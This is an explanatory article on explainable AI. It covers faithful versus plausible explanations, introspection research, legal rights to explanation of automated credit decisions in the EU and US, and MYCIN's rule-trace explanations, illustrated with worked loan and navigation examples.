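# Explainable AI: giving people the chain of reasoning behind an automated decision

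## Why watching what a system does is not enough

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into methods for showing people how an automated system reached a decision. Software now helps to screen loan applications, read medical scans and advise judges on whether a defendant is likely to reoffend, and the people who are affected by the results, or have to answer for them, often want to know what led to them. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) traces the field back to the expert systems of the 1970s, which worked through hand-written rules and could offer a logical rationale for a conclusion. Many newer methods highlight the inputs that mattered most to a neural network, whose knowledge is stored as numbers that nobody can read as rules. When Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso built an explanation system for simulated soldiers in 2004, their ideal was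 still an "easily understood chain of reasoning".

A sceptic might ask why anyone needs such a chain when it is possible to watch what the system does.

### One turn, three possible chains

Suppose a car is heading north on a motorway, and its navigation system tells the driver to leave at the next junction. A live traffic feed may have reported a queue ahead, so that the motorway would take 40 minutes and the old road beside it 25, and the program picks the quicker route. Or the car may have enough fuel for only 50 kilometres while the next motorway filling station is 60 away, so a rule sends it to the pumps just off the junction. Or the car's map may date from before the northern stretch of the motorway opened, so the old road is the only way north it shows. Someone watching from a bridge would see the car take the same slip road in each case.

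Further observations can separate these chains, provided that they vary the right things. If exactly one of the three is at work, four drives would go as follows:

| Conditions on the drive | Congestion | Low fuel | Outdated map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue ahead, tank low | exit | exit | exit |
| Clear road, tank low | stay | exit | exit |
| Queue ahead, tank full | exit | stay | exit |
| Clear road, tank full | stay | stay | exit |

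Suppose a car leaves the motorway, and the reason could be an outdated map, congestion or low fuel. At most two test drives are needed to find out which. The first is on a clear road with a full tank. If the car still leaves the motorway, the reason is the outdated map. If it stays on, the second drive is in a queue with a full tank, and the car will leave the motorway if the reason was congestion but not if it was low fuel.

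They settle it because the observer had a list of three possible explanations and could choose the conditions. A log of past trips offers neither advantage. If this driver always travels on Friday evenings at the end of the week's tank, every entry belongs to the top row of the table, and we learn no more from a thousand entries than from one. The list of three explanations is also far too short. A program with the crude rule "on Fridays after five, leave at junction 14" fits the same log perfectly.

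If the turn depends on ten yes-or-no facts, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible situations. A rule assigns "exit" or "stay" to each of them, so there are 2^1,024 possible rules. After drives in 100 different situations, 924 remain unobserved, and 2^924 rules still fit every entry in the log. People narrow these down by preferring simple rules or rules that an engineer would plausibly write. They are often right, but their preference comes from outside the log.

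Even a log of all 1,024 situations would not show the chain of reasoning behind each decision. One program might calculate and compare both travel times for each decision, while another looks up the answer in a table that somebody computed last year. The two programs always choose the same turn but have almost no steps in common, and the difference matters when the roads change or someone has to repair the program. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found that tests of explanations often rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two route programs contradict half of this assumption, because they make the same predictions but reason differently.

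### The record, the causes, the reasons and the account

A decision is the selection of one option, here the exit, from those open to the system. A trace is a record, made while the system runs, of the steps it took. In this example, the steps were reading the traffic feed, computing 40 minutes for one road and 25 for the other, and selecting the smaller number. The log of turns is not a trace because it records only where the car went. A chain of reasoning is the ordered series of steps, each supporting the next, that leads from inputs and knowledge to the decision. A trace may contain this chain along with thousands of steps that made no difference. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), by Barez, Wu and colleagues, defines an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced a particular output.

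A justification is the reason why a step or rule is a sound one to use, as distinct from the fact that the program used it. For the congestion chain it might be that the feed updates every minute and that drivers on this road care more about time than distance. (Usage varies. Mueller and colleagues note that some writers call any account of a single decision a justification, to set it apart from an account of how the whole system works.)

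In the outdated map example, all of these differ. The record of actions shows a car leaving at junction 14. The cause inside the computation is a stretch of road missing from a data file. If the motorway is open and clear, there are no reasons that would make the decision sound, because the map is wrong, even though "take the quickest route on the map" is a good rule. The account on the driver's screen may read "Faster route found" because a designer attached that line to every change of route. If there happens to be a queue that evening, the turn does save time, which is a good reason for it but played no part in producing it.

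A list of influential inputs, such as "traffic feed 70 per cent, fuel gauge 30 per cent", ranks what mattered to the turn. A chain of reasoning gives the steps from those inputs to the turn: the queue made the motorway slower, and the fuel level then ruled out the longer of two detours. Barez and colleagues ask for these steps when they require a faithful explanation to describe correctly how the important factors relate to one another.

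### Faithful and plausible

The explanation on the car's screen can fail in two independent ways, and Jacovi and Goldberg supply the standard terms for them. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the decision.

Suppose the outdated map caused the turn, but the screen shows "Heavy traffic ahead". The driver can see brake lights and has no reason to doubt the message, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Now suppose the screen shows "No road north of junction 14" while she is looking at several lanes of motorway running north. This explanation is faithful because it describes exactly what happened in the program, but it is so implausible that she will take it for a glitch. The unfaithful message does more harm because it hides a fault that the faithful one would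 have led her to report.

Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but doesn't reflect how the model reached its prediction may be the worst case, because the judge acts on it, with legal consequences.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot test whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people perform better with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking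 highlights, catch more errors and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

Perfect faithfulness is an unrealistic standard. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it does not match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, and to say when a method is faithful enough to use. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that an explanation may skip most of the computation as long as it gets the causally important parts right.

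### Asking the one who decided

When we can't tell from a person's behaviour why they did something, we usually ask them. A driver who left the motorway can say that she was low on petrol, and most listeners will need no further explanation.

The best-known evidence against doing so comes from two psychologists, Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies they set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop and invited 52 passers-by to say which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned where the stockings lay, and when the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, virtually all of them denied it, usually with a worried look. (The position effect was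 an accident. The researchers had been trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments.)

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from this and a range of other studies that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. They argued that people explain a choice by consulting a general theory about what would plausibly cause such a choice. In the terms above, the resulting explanations are plausible, but they are faithful only when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

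The stocking study may not support that conclusion. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), take up an objection that Smith and Miller first raised in 1978. Shoppers tend to examine a row of goods from left to right. If each shopper follows the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last, prefer this one", she will choose the right-most of several identical pairs. When she then gives quality as her reason, she correctly reports what she was comparing, because position affected only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks liken the original claim to telling someone who viewed flats from Monday to Thursday, and took the last, that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

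The objection holds only if shoppers followed some such rule, and nobody asked them whether they did. But it shows that a test of self-report must specify which link in the chain the report should match. According to a commentary printed with Newell and Shanks's paper, people had no good reason for choosing between identical stockings, so the question practically invited them to make one up. The debate continues in *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), which argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a mental process with the process itself.

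Newer experiments ask people to choose between options that really differ. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 1,144 participants. Those who made decisions chose 100 times between two homes or two films that varied on nine attributes, such as size or nearby traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the same weights from the choices alone. Reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in the two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Paid observers who saw all of a person's choices were less accurate about the weights than the person was, which is evidence against the idea that people only theorise about themselves as an outsider would.

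They did worse at identifying their whole method of choosing, such as whether they had looked at a single attribute and ignored the rest. Only 35 to 47 per cent got it right, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. So people seem to know what mattered to them better than how they combined it. The team judged these answers against a model fitted to behaviour, which brings back a mild form of the motorway problem, though they did check that their procedure recovered the right answer from simulated choosers whose method they knew.

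### Predicting a choice and explaining it

Researchers now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, to predict what people will choose, and the same model will readily write out a reason for the choice. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that crediting the models with explaining these decisions conflates three claims that need different evidence.

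Decision prediction is the claim that a model captures patterns in what people choose, and accuracy on choices it has not seen supports it. Rationale generation is the claim that the model writes coherent and psychologically informed reasons, which human judges can assess. Decision explanation is the claim that the model's account matches whatever actually produced or shaped the person's choice. A passenger who has ridden along every Friday for a year may always predict that the driver will exit at junction 14, and may have a sensible explanation involving traffic, without knowing that the driver exits there because the fuel gauge is low. In Wang's view, accurate predictions and plausible reasons are not enough to establish decision explanation, because a system that predicts first and writes its reasons afterwards would have both.

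Wang sets four conditions for accepting an account of how a person made a choice. Researchers should state whether the account is supposed to track a preference, a rule, what the person paid attention to, or something else. They should show that the evidence would come out differently for a weaker rival, such as a model that is given the choice and then writes a reason to fit it. They should match the test to the target, for example by using eye movements to test a claim about attention, or by changing the circumstances in which a preference would matter to test a claim about that preference. Finally, they should limit their conclusion to the task and the people in the study.

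Wang's worked example concerns gambles, and a constructed pair of gambles can illustrate such a test. Someone declines a coin toss that would win her £110 or lose her £100. A language model predicts the refusal and attributes it to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. Ordinary risk aversion, a dislike of uncertain outcomes, predicts the refusal equally well. She is then offered a choice between £100 for certain and a toss for £210 or nothing. The two outcomes of the toss are as far apart as before, so risk aversion should still make her decline the toss, but she can no longer lose money. If she refused the first toss because of loss aversion, and she counts losses from what she had before the offer, she should now be inclined to accept. Her choice is therefore evidence of why she refused the first toss, which further correct predictions about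 similar tosses would not provide, however many there were.

Wang points out that even if the text a model writes reflects the model's own computation, it would explain the model's prediction but not the human decision. Tests of chain of thought, the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer, often find that the text does not reflect that computation.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some of its opponents disagree mainly about the word "explanation". Those who value prediction most can use accurate models without calling them explanations, and a rationale may be useful to a reader whatever its origin. A harder objection to answer is that people's own reports are partial and sometimes invented, as the stocking study suggests, so it seems unfair to hold a language model to a higher standard.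 Wang answers that psychologists do not take people's reports on trust either. Morris and colleagues, for example, checked each participant's reports against 100 choices that participant had made and against the guesses of paid strangers.

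## Deciding what must be explained, and to whom

Wang's first condition for explaining a person's choice was that researchers state what the explanation should track. People who build explanation systems must do the same and also decide who will read the explanation. A driver deciding whether to trust her navigation system and an engineer trying to repair it need to know different things about the same turn. So the builders begin with a specification that lists the questions the system must answer, the people who will ask them and the information each answer requires.

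### The questions

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, launched a four-year programme on explainable machine learning in 2016. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA described the problem as partly a result of AI's success. People could follow the reasoning of the early systems, but those systems were expensive to build and coped badly with real-world complexity, and machine learning overtook them.

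DARPA planned to fund several teams to build explainable models, along with the displays and dialogues that would present the explanations, and one team to bring together what psychologists know about explanation. The builders would spend 18 months on test problems of their own, then 30 months on common problems chosen by a government evaluator. One strategy DARPA suggested was to treat a model as a black box, watch its inputs and outputs, and "rationalize" plausible explanations of its reasoning. Anyone writing a specification has to decide whether such explanations are good enough, since they may be plausible without being faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

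The explanations were intended for an end user who depends on the system, such as an intelligence analyst who needs to know why an algorithm recommended investigating some activity. DARPA added in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that this user is an expert in the subject but not in AI. That leaves out anyone the decision is about, such as the person under investigation.

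DARPA's *XAI Industry Day Presentation*, a briefing for prospective applicants, lists six things that a user might ask about a system:

- why it acted as it did
- why it did not choose another option
- in which cases it succeeds
- in which cases it fails
- when the user can rely on it
- how the user can put a mistake right

Two more belong with them: "how does it work in general?" and "what if the facts were different?"

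An invented loan refusal shows what each answer must include. A woman applies to borrow €10,000. The lender's program adds up points for four facts about her and approves anyone who scores 60 or more. She scores 54, so the program refuses the loan.

| Factor | Her file | Her points | Average points, applicants who just passed | Average points, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | 18 | 17 | 18 |
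| Share of income spent on debt payments | 45% | 6 | 15 | 13 |
| Time in current job | 8 months | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| Missed payments in two years | none | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| Total | | 54 | 61 | 65 |

For debt, the program gives 20 points if payments take less than 20 per cent of income, 14 if they take 20 to 35 per cent, 10 up to 40 per cent and 6 above that. For time in the job, it gives 8 points in the first year, 11 in the second, 14 in the third and fourth, and 20 after that.

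These general rules and the sources of the data are enough to answer "How does it work?" Answering "Why did you do that?" requires the facts of this case and the steps that used them, for example that debt payments at 45 per cent earned 6 points and that the total of 54 was less than 60. If the program kept a trace, its builders can extract these steps from it. The medical program MYCIN did much the same in the 1970s when doctors typed WHY or HOW.

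Answering "Why not something else?" requires a calculation that the program never made. When a program refuses an application, its trace records the refusal but not what approval would have required. Someone has to name the alternative outcome and work out where the applicant fell short of it.

For "what if?", someone has to run the program again with different inputs. There are at least three ways for this applicant to pass:

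- She could cut her debt payments from €1,080 to below €840, which is 35 per cent of her income, and score 62.
- She could stay in her job for another 16 months and score 60.
- She could cut her payments to below €960 and wait four months, which would bring her to 61.

The last may be the easiest, but an explanation that changes one fact at a time would miss it. All three answers describe the program, not her life. If she takes a better-paid job to lower her debt percentage, her time in the job resets to zero. The lender may also change its rules before she applies again.

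To answer "when do you fail?" or "when can I trust you?", a person needs a record of the outcomes of many past decisions, preferably broken down by kind of applicant, rather than a trace of a single decision. Lenders' records are incomplete because they can count the borrowers who failed to repay, but they rarely learn whether the people they turned away would have repaid. They can therefore know much less about their mistaken refusals than about their mistaken approvals.

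An answer to "How do I correct an error?" must give the source of every input and name someone with the power to change it. Suppose the applicant's file still includes a car loan costing €300 a month that she finished repaying in the spring. Her real payments are €780, or 32.5 per cent of her income, which would have given her 62 points and the loan she applied for. The program's arithmetic is correct, so checking it will not reveal the mistake.

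### What people want from an answer

Miller (2019) complained in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to each other.

One of his main findings is that people ask contrastive questions, such as "why this decision and not that one?", even when they leave the alternative unspoken. When the applicant asks "why did you refuse me?", she may mean "why did you not approve me?" The natural answer is then her debt, where she falls furthest short of people who just passed. She may instead mean "why did you refuse me when you approved my brother, who earns less?" Then the answer is whatever separates the two of them, which is not her income. Or she may mean "why did you refuse me when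 you approved me last year?" If she had the same income and debts then, but had been in her old job for five years, she would have scored 66. In that case the answer is her change of job, and a letter about her debts would puzzle her, since they were no obstacle before.

Contrastive questions, which ask why a system made one decision rather than another, make an explanation shorter because it can leave out whatever the two cases have in common. They also make it easier to answer the wrong question, since the system may assume a different alternative from the one the user has in mind. A system can guess the most likely alternative or let the user choose one, as some systems for explaining plans do.

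Miller also found that people want a few selected causes, not all of them. They prefer causes that were unusual or within someone's control to background conditions that were just as necessary. The refusal depended on the pass mark as much as on the debts, but few people would give the pass mark of 60 as the reason. Statistics also satisfy people less than causes do. An applicant who hears that "most people with your profile are refused" learns nothing about why. Explanation is also a social act, in which a good explainer considers what the listener already knows.

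These findings describe which explanations people ask for and accept from one another, so they are largely about what is plausible. Selecting only some causes can do harm when the lender chooses them, because a lender that may mention two causes out of ten can pick the two least embarrassing. The preference for causes over statistics also doesn't suit every reader. A loan officer deciding whether to overrule the program needs to know how often it is wrong about people like this applicant.

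### One refusal, three chains

The developer needs the longest chain. It starts with the raw credit bureau record and its date, followed by the scorecard version, the conversion of €1,080 into 45 per cent, the points for each factor, the total and the comparison with 60. It should be complete enough for her to rerun the decision and get the same result. Her contrastive question might be "Why does the file contain €1,080 when the applicant's bank statement adds up to €780?" The answer leads her to the car loan, and then to a data feed that the lender refreshes only twice a year. She then has to repair the feed, which may have caused other refusals.

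The loan officer needs to know which facts decided the case, what justifies the rules that used them, and how far her authority extends, but not which software versions were running. Suppose the lender gives few points for a short time in a job because people in new jobs are more likely to lose them. The applicant is a nurse who moved from one hospital to another, so this justification hardly applies to her. An officer who knows only that "time in job" lowered the nurse's score cannot make that argument, even if the explanation is faithful.

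The applicant needs something that she can check and act on:

> Your monthly debt payments of €1,080 take up 45 per cent of your income of €2,400. They include €300 for a car loan, according to a credit bureau record from January. Together with your eight months in your present job, this gave you a score of 54, and we lend at 60 or above. If your payments had been below €840, you would have scored 62. If you have repaid the car loan, we will score your application again once you send us the closing statement.

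This letter leaves out most of the program, including two of the four factors. It includes the incorrect figure, its source and what would happen if she corrected it. The lender could also offer a sufficient reason, meaning a minimal set of facts about her that guarantees the refusal whatever the other facts are, but that would be less useful to someone who wants to know what to change.

The three chains may differ in length and vocabulary, but they must all describe the same computation. If the officer's screen shows debt as the main cause while the developer's trace shows that a fraud filter had already rejected the application, at least one account is unfaithful.

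### The legal minimum in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person still has the right to have a human intervene, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

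In the GDPR, the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and not legally binding. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded in 2016 that the regulation contained no right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming that it did not have to tell her any more because the information was a trade secret. It had told her a score and that it had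 given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. The information it sent her also showed very good credit standing, although its profiling had led the operator to turn her down.

An Austrian federal court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the City of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. CK sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the surrounding twelve months, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

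The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Because of the word "actually", the explanation must be faithful to the real process, and a plausible story written afterwards to fit the score would not be enough. The Court also held that if the real profiling differed from the result sent to CK, the company had to explain the difference.

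In the Court's view, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The developer's trace would therefore not be an adequate answer to the applicant, even though it is the most complete account anyone has. A company also cannot excuse itself by pointing out how complicated its system is. For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The sentence about €840 in the applicant's letter is an explanation of this kind.

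The Court treated the accuracy of the data as a separate matter. CK's right to check her data comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give access to the data. Our applicant should therefore ask for both her data and the explanation, because an accurate account of how the lender used a wrong figure satisfies only her right to an explanation.

If a company thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the Court of Justice requires it to give the information to the supervisory authority or a court. That authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also held that the GDPR does not permit a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

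An earlier judgment, *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), largely prevents lenders from avoiding Article 22 by buying credit scores from another company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under this judgment, producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. These rules could still change, because a separate proposal to amend the GDPR and other laws had not yet completed the EU's legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

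### The AI Act's new right

If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the decision may no longer be solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, is meant to cover such cases. It lets a person demand an explanation from an organisation that based a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

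Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and that summer's amendments did not change the date. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying high-risk systems and the duties of the companies that make and use them. It also gave providers of existing systems that generate text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to start marking that content as artificial. Neither delay covers Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Act became generally applicable.

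It is doubtful that an applicant can do much with the right at present. The high-risk duties for uses such as credit assessment now start on 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 already applies to decisions that use high-risk systems, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not yet apply. The European Union also kept an exemption for older systems. If a system was put into service before the Chapter III rules apply, the Act covers its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Read literally, this would exempt a private lender's current scorecard from Article 86 until the lender significantly changes its design. A court might read the provisions differently, but until one does, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

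### Adverse-action notices in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty that covers both human and automated decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons, either in the notice of refusal or on request. The lender can't say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or meet its internal standards, so "your score was 54 and we require 60" would be unlawful as a complete answer.

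The official interpretation of Regulation B suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also describes two acceptable ways for a lender with a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either people who only just passed or applicants in general. In the invented case, the two methods give different answers. Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 9 points short on debt and 3 on time in her job, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 7 points short on debt and 9 on time in her job, so time in her job is the main reason. Both orders accurately reflect the same scorecard, but they answer different contrastive questions, in Miller's terms.

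The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that lists only "debt payments relative to income" and "length of employment" could meet the requirement without containing any chain of reasoning.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, published circulars on how the duty to give specific reasons applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. The duty comes from the Act and the regulation, so it would remain even if every circular on the subject were withdrawn. Neither the Act nor the regulation contains an exception for models that nobody can interpret.

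### Whether a lawful explanation helps anyone contest a decision

In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Edwards and Veale argued that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people are looking for. People harmed by an algorithm usually want the harm undone, which an explanation does not do. Few have the time, money or expertise to use an explanation to challenge a decision successfully. Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which giving individuals information takes the place of protecting them.

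The refused loan partly supports them. The American notice would point the applicant to her debts, but she might spend months trying to reduce them without learning that the lender had counted a loan she no longer has. A European explanation limited to the sentence "with debt payments below 35 per cent of your income you would have passed" is better, because she might notice the discrepancy if she thought to work out her own percentage. Only a letter that includes the figures and their sources would show her the mistake directly.

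One reply to this objection draws on *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), a response to other papers, including the one by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. In it, Selbst and Powles argued that the GDPR should be read according to its purpose, so that information counts as meaningful only if it enables people to exercise their rights. The Court of Justice later reasoned similarly, holding that the main purpose of the explanation is to enable people to express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. On this reading, an explanation that is useless for contesting a decision is legally inadequate.

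This reply answers the complaint about content better than the complaint about effort. CK won in the Austrian federal court in October 2019. The Luxembourg court ruled more than five years later and sent the case back to Vienna. The dispute was over a phone contract for €10 a month, and most people would have given up and switched to another company.

An individual explanation also cannot reveal a pattern across applicants. Suppose the scorecard's points for time in a job count heavily against women returning to work after having children, although they repay as reliably as anyone else. Each woman could receive a clear, accurate letter saying that her short employment lowered her score and that staying in her job longer would raise it. Somebody has to compare the decisions across many applicants to discover that the rule is bad, which is why Edwards and Veale put more hope in audits and in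 checks on a system before anyone uses it.

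## Recording the steps of a rule-based decision

Once the builders of a system have decided which questions it must answer, they have to make it store the information needed to answer them. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, asked doctors about patients with serious bacterial infections, worked out which organisms were probably responsible and recommended drugs. It used a stored record of its reasoning steps to answer questions about its decisions.

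The explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Shortliffe added a command called RULE that displayed the rule behind the program's current question. The rule appeared in the programming language LISP, but the team agreed at its weekly meetings that doctors could use the display if it were in English. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY, added a second command, HOW, and built the record that both commands depend on.

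### Rules and goals

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted of about 200 if-then rules in 1975 and about 500 later. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (one of the two groups into which a laboratory test called gram staining sorts most bacteria), then there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*.

The program worked by backward chaining, starting from a goal and looking for rules that could achieve it. To identify an organism, it took the rules whose conclusions were about identity. If it hadn't yet determined whether a rule's condition was true, it made that a new goal and looked for rules that could settle it. It could also pursue a goal by asking the doctor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, contrast this with systems that start from the data and apply a rule as soon as the known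 facts match its conditions.

Backward chaining is convenient for explanation. MYCIN used it and asked a question only when a rule needed the answer, so a doctor could always find out which rule had prompted a question.

The program recorded its work in a history tree. Each node is a goal, and it holds any question the program put to the doctor, the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, which condition failed. When a rule gives rise to a new goal, the new node hangs below the one containing that rule. The tree therefore preserves what each step was for, which a plain log of events, like those that later systems kept for simulated soldiers, need not do. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of the 1977 paper, print part of one. With its codes spelled out, it looks like this:

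- Goal: the identity of organism 1. Question 7. Rule 009 failed at its first condition; Rule 003 succeeded.
  - Goal: its gram stain. Question 11. No rules.
  - Goal: its category. Rule 037 succeeded.
    - Goal: whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Question 15. No rules.

### Question 15

In the consultation that Scott and colleagues use to illustrate the commands, the doctor types WHY after the program asks question 15. The word could mean several things, so the program first prints the question it will answer: why is it important to determine whether the patient caught this infection in hospital?

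The answer is that this will help determine the organism's category. The program then displays Rule 037, separating the established conditions from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*.

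The doctor types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. The program moves up one goal and displays Rule 003. It has already established that the blood culture came from a sterile source. Once it has the category, it can compare the organism with the category's members. Those that match on certain properties become likely identities, with a strength of 0.9.

She then types HOW 1.3 to ask about the third condition in the first answer, that the organism is facultative. The program replies that Rule 027 gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). Finally, she types HOW 1.1 to ask how it established that the organism is gram-negative, and it replies "You said so", with a reference to question 11.

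WHY traces the tree upward from the current question to the main goal, while HOW traces it downward from a conclusion to the rules and answers beneath it. Many branches, including this one, end in an answer the doctor typed. The program has no way to detect whether she misread the slide, just as the lender's program had no way to detect that the applicant had repaid her car loan, but the doctor can see which answer to check.

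The printed tree doesn't quite match the printed consultation. In the tree, Rule 009 fails at its first condition, which requires a negative gram stain, but the stain in the consultation is negative. The rule should have failed at its second condition, which requires a round organism, because this one is rod-shaped. The two figures probably come from different runs. A reader can notice the mismatch from a few lines of each, which is a point in the format's favour.

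### From code to English

Nobody wrote these explanations one at a time. The team built all the rules from a library of 60 basic expressions and gave each expression a template. Rule 009, for example, ends with this line:

`(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`

The template for CONCLUDE specifies the positions of the object, the attribute, the attribute's value, the certainty of the rule's conditions and the strength of the rule. The program fills in the English names that the rule writers supplied and turns 800 into "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)". It can explain a new rule made from the same expressions without further work.

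Templates also let the program search its rules. To find every rule that can conclude *Neisseria*, it checks which of the rules about identity have *Neisseria* in the value position. It uses these searches to answer general questions about its methods. When a user asks how it decides that an organism might be *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, it replies that such rules generally use the site of the culture, the gram stain and the organism's shape, and offers to print any of five rules.

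### How certainty passes along the chain

Most of MYCIN's rules had exceptions, so the program gave its conclusions certainty factors, numbers from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). The method became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to the encyclopedia article *The Certainty-Factor Model*.

Suppose a rule has two conditions and a strength of 0.8. The doctor is certain of the first condition (1.0) but less sure of the second (0.7). Since the rule requires both, the program uses the lower figure, and then multiplies it by the strength of the rule:

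min(1.0, 0.7) = 0.7

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

Now a second rule contributes 0.3 in favour of the same conclusion. For two positive factors X and Y, the program calculates X + Y(1 − X):

0.56 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.692

The second rule closes 30 per cent of the gap between 0.56 and certainty. The order in which the two rules run does not affect the result.

Evidence against a conclusion was harder to handle. The first version of the program added up the evidence on each side and subtracted one total from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team's account of the method, gives the example of eight or nine rules that together raise a conclusion to 0.999. A single contrary rule of 0.8 then reduced it to 0.199, so the program disregarded the conclusion, as it did any that did not exceed 0.2. From about 1977, the program divided the sum of two opposing factors by 1 minus the smaller of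 their absolute values, which in this case gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99. In the constructed example, a third rule contributing −0.3 would give 0.392 / 0.7 = 0.56, exactly cancelling the effect of the second rule.

The doctor can follow some of this arithmetic. When she asks how the program knows that the organism is *E. coli*, it reports that she gave this a certainty of 0.3 and that three rules raised the total to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. But the figures are easy to misread. The 0.8 printed with Rule 037 is the certainty of its conclusion if every condition is certain. The condition that the organism was facultative had a certainty of only 0.8, so the rule could contribute at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The answer to WHY listed "facultative" as already established, and the doctor learned of the doubt only because she typed HOW.

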